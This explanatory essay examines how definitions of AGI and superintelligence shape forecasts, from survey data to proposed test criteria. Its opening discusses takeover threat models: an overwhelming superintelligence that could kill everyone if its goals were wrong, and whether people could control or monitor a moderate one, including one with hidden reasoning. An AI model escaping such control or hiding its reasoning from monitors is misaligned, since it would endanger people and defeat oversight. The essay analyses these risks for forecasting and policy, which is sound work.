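People who worry about AI taking over the world have their own reason to distinguish kinds of superintelligence. In one online discussion, a participant proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could keep up only by changing themselves to a similar degree. A "moderate" superintelligence would be smarter than any person, but careful people might still control it. The participant thought that building the overwhelming kind would probably kill everyone unless its goals were almost exactly right, but that people could survive building the moderate kind.

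Others objected that "superintelligence" without a qualifier had always meant an enormous advantage over humans, and that accepting a weaker meaning would let companies apply the word to any system with a few superhuman skills. One of them drew a comparison with Superman, who is far stronger than the strongest man. The historical claim is fair, and it matches the words "far" and "greatly" in the older definitions. But people already use the term for both slight and vast superiority, so a writer who needs the distinction has to make it explicit.

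A better objection is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on its opponent. A society with secure computers and good monitoring might withstand an AI that would defeat a careless society. A thousand moderate systems that coordinate closely may also be more dangerous than one stronger system, and it isn't obvious what should count as one system. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. Anyone who agrees would not be reassured to learn that a top researcher's job doesn't require superintelligence.

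An ordinary job cannot reveal overwhelming superintelligence, because employers design jobs for people. At most, it can show that a machine does the job better than the person who would otherwise do it. Comparing a machine with humanity requires tasks on which humanity, or at least a very large organisation, has done its best.

### What a criterion would need

This became a practical problem on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

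They suggest using perplexity as a shared measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones. Its definition doesn't involve any job, so the objection about top researchers doesn't apply. But like the Legg-Hutter measure, perplexity ranks systems without showing where people fall in the ranking, which a limit "relative to people" requires.

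According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is sensible for safety, but it would not separate superintelligence from excellent human-level work, because a mediocre model with hidden reasoning could cross the threshold before a brilliant one with visible reasoning.

A criterion that did separate them would have to fix the following:

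| What to specify | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The people or group to beat | Beating one professor and beating a whole research field count as the same thing |
| The size of the lead | A 5% improvement on the best person is enough |
| The range of fields | A chess program qualifies |
| The number of copies, their speed and the budget | The same model passes or fails depending on how many chips it has |
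| The tools the people may use, with a date | They can use the AI they are competing against |

A research job can still be one item in such a test. It can't be the whole test, however senior the researcher.

DeepMind's version fills in most of the table except the budget, but nobody is going to hire 30,000 experts for ten years to run the test. Examiners could instead compare an AI with the published research of 2010 to 2020. They could choose twenty fields, give the AI only what people knew in 2010, and see whether it got further in one year than each field got in ten. This test would be easier to pass, because the real fields were less well coordinated than DeepMind's imaginary teams. It would also need a model with no trace of the following decade in its training data, which has kept anyone from running Hassabis's test properly. Any necessary experiments that nobody did at the time would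 have to be done now.

The obsolescence test is easier to run. A laboratory could assign similar projects at random to its AI alone and to its AI working with its best researchers, then ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which was which. If the researchers still made the work better, that would be strong evidence against superintelligence. If they made no difference in research, the laboratory would have to repeat the test with its lawyers, engineers and managers.

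## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different events. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is the clearest evidence of how much the wording matters, because researchers from the same pool gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event.

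### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider when machines could do the work, not when they would be adopted.

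Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the years in which the forecasts reach 50%, along with those from two earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are often called medians, but they are not the middle respondent's answers. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts is much smaller at the 10% level. The 2023 forecast gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037.

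The second date should not be so much later than the first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every task in surgery, including deciding whether to operate. Choosing which tasks to do is itself a task, and AI Impacts had told respondents to set aside anything that only a human can offer. Engineers might need a few years to combine these abilities into a system that could hold a job, but it is hard to see why they would need 69 years.

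### Why the dates might differ

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that AI Impacts told only the people it asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This explains the gap only if the other respondents thought disruption quite likely. Suppose they gave machines a 75% chance of doing everything by 2100 if science continued. Their overall forecast would fall below 50% only if they put the chance of a disruption that stopped AI altogether above one in three. Their answers would then depend as much on whether they expected science to continue as on what they expected of AI.

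The people asked about occupations also answered several other questions before the main one. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. Another result from the survey fits this explanation. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. But they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task, which would include solving such a problem, within 24. Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but people seem to give a later date for a specific difficult task than for "every task".

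The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), mentions two other possible explanations. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. That can't be the main reason, since the survey's 50% date for AI wiring a new house was only 17 years away. Respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. This is easy to believe, because professional readers have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey question asked only about capability.

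Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, although it would be simple to do. AI Impacts could ask half of the people who get the question about tasks to consider the same occupations first, and see whether they give different dates. Smaller changes in wording have had large effects. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away when AI Impacts named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when it named a year and asked for the probability.

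The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 are not a good guide to what researchers believe now. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, three years after the survey, when the forecast was 27 years. And when AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work.

### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts, as well as superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. For the survey of April and May 2026, the organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The organisers fixed the human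 standard at its 2025 level.

This definition specifies most of what OpenAI's charter leaves undefined. It is stricter than the AI Impacts definition about whom the AI has to outperform, but more lenient about physical work and cost. A system that cost four times as much as an accountant could qualify, even though few firms would use it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports can easily omit this condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen makes the experts' date later. Their conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 become overall chances of 40% and 60%, so a rough interpolation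 puts the overall chance at 50% in 2057 or 2058.

The question is also about the panel's opinion, and only indirectly about AI. An expert might expect AGI in 2035 but think that cautious colleagues would need until 2040 to agree. The organisers have previously confused forecasts of an event with forecasts of the panel's opinion about it. They reported one result as the probability that a scenario would happen, then corrected it to the share of panelists that experts expected to choose that scenario, as discussed under *Introducing LEAP*. Experts who expect 23% of a panel to choose a scenario may still be almost certain that it won't happen.

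A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so the survey has two definitions of AGI on the same page.

The expert date may reflect habit as well as evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The date forecast in 2023 for AI to do every task was 24 years away, as was the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050.

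### What each forecast is about

Forecasts from inside the industry are much earlier. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, and "full AGI" as one that can also match what exceptional people do.

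Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala describes this as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", but Hassabis has said he means all of them, and he proposed the 1911 test to check for the rarest abilities. His AGI is therefore closer to Legg's full version. The two DeepMind founders' dates are only a year or two apart, which suggests that either Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg or both expect AI to progress quickly from typical to exceptional ability.

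The AI Futures Project avoids the term "AGI". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They describe this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. It is easier to reach than full automation, if that means people add nothing, because human researchers could still improve the work of AI that outperforms them.

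The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions with detailed rules. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do all of the following:

- pass the kind of Turing test that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
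- learn to explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

The harder question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy with the same title on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, reproduces the rule that the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges can send text, images and audio, and they try to expose the machine. The system must also do well on a wide-ranging knowledge test and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware.

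A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by Barnett and two AI experts can settle the harder question. The date that counts is when somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the proof came later.

In October 2025, the Metaculus estimates were August 2027 for the easier question and October 2033 for the harder one. A copy of the harder question saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows September 2032. Manifold's version of the harder question uses the same rules but showed an expected date in 2036, so the definition can't explain the difference between the two sites. The difference may partly arise because an expected date is an average, which a few bets on the distant future can pull later than the median.

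Precise rules can still fail to capture what people mean by AGI. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that met Metaculus's criteria would not deserve to be called AGI. That market has no written definition of AGI either, and its creator will decide the outcome by whether they feel comfortable using the term.

### Sorting the forecasts by stage

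It helps to sort these forecasts by whether they predict a capability, its use or its effect. Sarma and colleagues date a capability from when it first exists, even if only inside the company that built it. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

| Forecast | Has to exist | Has to be public | Has to be in wide use |
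|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Yes | Unstated | No |
| Hassabis, all human mental abilities | Yes | Unstated | No |
| Metaculus, both questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| LEAP | Yes | Yes, and on sale | No |
| AI Impacts, both questions | Yes, or a leading laboratory could build it | No | No |

All of these forecasts are about when AI will reach a given capability, but people often quote them as if they gave dates for mass unemployment or rapid economic growth.

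Sarma and colleagues also explain that Metaculus dates tend to be early because the site has to settle bets using conditions that somebody can check, and a short list of such conditions is usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind it. The estimate for the harder question still moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 under the same heading, so definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

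### One future, many dates

An imagined sequence of events shows how far apart the dates could be even if everybody agreed on the facts:

| Date | Event | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A released model passes the easier Turing test and finishes the video game level, having met the other conditions | Metaculus, weakly general AI |
| June 2027 | Inside one company, AI agents do better research than the world's best researchers could without AI | AI Futures Project |
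| November 2027 | The company releases an agent that can do the mental work of a typical person | Legg |
| May 2029 | A new version matches people in every mental ability, including inventing scientific theories | Hassabis |
| 2031 | With robot arms attached, it builds the model car and passes the two-hour Turing test | Metaculus, general AI |
| 2034 | It outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation, at eight times their cost | Nothing |
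| 2036 | The cost falls to five times theirs | LEAP's definition |
| 2037 | Most of the LEAP panel agrees that this is AGI | LEAP's question |
| 2042 | Robots can do all remaining physical tasks better and more cheaply than people | Both AI Impacts questions |
| 2055 | Most employers have replaced most of their staff | AI Impacts' second question, if misread as being about adoption |

The first and last capability dates are 15 years apart. In 2030, Legg could say that AGI had existed for more than two years while a LEAP panelist said it was still years away, without either being wrong about what any machine could do. For several months in 2027, outsiders couldn't have known that the AI Futures Project's forecast had come true. If the company had publicly described the 2031 system in 2030, Metaculus would use the earlier date.

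The events could also happen in another order. Good robots might arrive before a machine that can invent theories, or falling computing costs might bring systems within LEAP's cost limit before any system meets its quality standard.

The biggest uncertainty is how close together the events would be. If AI researchers sped up AI research enough, everything from June 2027 to 2042 might happen within two or three years, and the choice of definition would hardly matter. If laboratories had to wait for chips, experiments and robots, the definition would matter for decades. People who expect a sudden change therefore have less reason to argue about definitions than people who expect a slow one.

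### Whether to drop the term

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge from inside. When all AI was narrow, "AGI" was a useful term for something much more capable. It might have remained useful if AI had progressed evenly, because systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI is brilliant at some things and poor at others, so it has met some definitions and is far from meeting the rest. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not.

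Toner wants people to name the change they expect. Someone worried about runaway progress can talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about permanent job losses can talk about AI that is as adaptable as people. Her other examples are AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration. She still accepts "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because she thinks such AI is far enough away for a vague word to be helpful.

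These milestones make it clearer why someone cares about a date, but some are no easier to test. Bennett and Chollet disagree about how to measure adaptability, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. One reader replied to Toner that people were already defining "superintelligence" in misleading ways. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people gives no starting point, which suggests that the reader was right to worry.

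Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating AGI as a milestone. They argued in a 2025 essay that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, because new technology first has to spread through workplaces, laws and habits. Unlike the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences, a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act that day. Sarma and colleagues take from Narayanan and Kapoor the example of electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing.

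The American job market in September 2026 offers some support for this view, since it looked much as it would have without Brockman's and Huang's announcements two months earlier. But this is weak evidence, because the announcements may have been wrong. Some effects could also come before the rest of the economy changes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a company whose AI took over its research would need to change only one workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a definition based on office work than against the AI Futures Project's milestone.

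Other critics think the problem is who writes the definitions. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that terms such as AGI serve the companies selling the technology. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, partly because the term creates an illusion of agreement and makes choices about values look technical.

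Some definitions of AGI in use measure work by pay or leave out physical work, and both choices are judgements about whose work counts. A company can also choose the definition that makes its product look finished. A definition that depends on such choices can still be useful. Statisticians choose who counts as unemployed, and the unemployment rate remains useful because they publish those choices and apply them consistently.

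### The drive to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that people shouldn't abandon the term AGI just because it has become more confusing. He compares it to driving to the Bay Area from across the country. For most of the trip, "I'm going to the Bay Area" is clear enough, but near the end the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. The description becomes ambiguous because the driver is close, though the Bay Area is still a real place.

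Irving is right that ambiguity doesn't show that a destination is unreal, but a cloud also looks less distinct as one approaches it, so ambiguity isn't evidence that the destination is real either. His picture is almost the same as Toner's, and they differ mainly in the conclusions they draw. Toner wants to define a more specific destination as AGI gets closer.

Irving's analogy may also understate the remaining disagreement. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart, little more than 2% of the drive from Chicago. In the imagined sequence, the capability dates span 15 years, more than half the time since researchers began using the term AGI in the early 2000s. On that scale, the destinations would be as far apart as San Francisco and Denver. If AI research accelerates sharply, they may be as close as San Francisco and San Jose.

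Agüera y Arcas thinks that AI reached AGI years ago, and Walsh thinks it has not arrived. They would have to agree on a definition of AGI before a measure of progress could settle their disagreement. AI also does not have to gain abilities in a fixed order, so it could prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably wire a house.

"AGI" is too vague a term for a contract, a law or a forecast with a date, because somebody eventually has to decide whether AGI has been built. The term is still useful for describing a general goal, as in "the company is trying to build AGI".

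### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry survey published by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the following year. The last prediction is, in full, "AGI 2027." The report also publicly grades its predictions from the previous year, and it recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027" and points out that it is the only one of the nine predictions without a definition. The year before, Benaich had predicted that AI agents would become important in online shopping and had attached numbers, including 5% of sales at a large retailer. Agents did begin to shop, but not on that scale, so the prediction counted as a miss. Readers learned something from that miss, but they will learn nothing from "AGI 2027" because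 people will disagree at the end of the year about whether AGI has arrived.

Lee also gives the best defence of leaving the definition out, which is that choosing one largely decides the answer. That is a good reason to ask several questions with different definitions, but not to ask one question with none.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when machines would "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in O\*NET, the American occupational database, and "collectively" meant that a different machine could do each one. The definition didn't specify what the machines could cost or how anyone would check that they had reached the threshold.

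One proper version of "AGI 2027" would be:

> Before 1 January 2028, will a company put on public sale a single AI system that can do at least 90% of 500 sampled office tasks at least as well as the median person paid to do them in 2025, at no greater cost?

The question needs rules to go with it:

| What to specify | Rule |
|---|---|
| The system | One product, with the tools included in the sale and nothing built specially for the test |
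| The tasks | 500 non-physical tasks, drawn at random from the 2025 edition of O\*NET in proportion to the hours people spend on them |
| Human help | One set of instructions for each task, then none |
| The cost | Computing and human checking, compared with a 2025 worker's pay for the task |
| The judges | Three people experienced in the work, who don't know which result came from the AI and decide by majority |
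| The date | The first day of public sale, even if testing finishes later |
| If nobody runs the test by 30 June 2028 | The question is void, because a missing test is not a failed one |

The examiners should publish the method of choosing tasks in advance but the tasks only afterwards, so that companies can't train for them. With a sample of 500 tasks, a score of 90% has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so a system on the threshold could pass or fail by luck. The forecasters would still know who had won.

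This question covers only one meaning of AGI. It tests separate tasks, so a system could pass without being able to hold a job, and passing would not show whether it could derive general relativity. A test for AGI in Hassabis's sense would be different but would have to settle the same points, as would a test for OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A forecast should also include a probability. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Legg's 65% came with agreed rules, he would score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrived in time and 0.42 if it didn't. Somebody who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One outcome would be little evidence of either forecaster's skill, so they need to answer many questions.

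Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose questions could be scored within a year, many of them about particular benchmarks. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. To separate the two groups, a survey would need questions about the years before 2030 on which their forecasts differ, such as how many of the 500 office tasks AI will be able to do each year.
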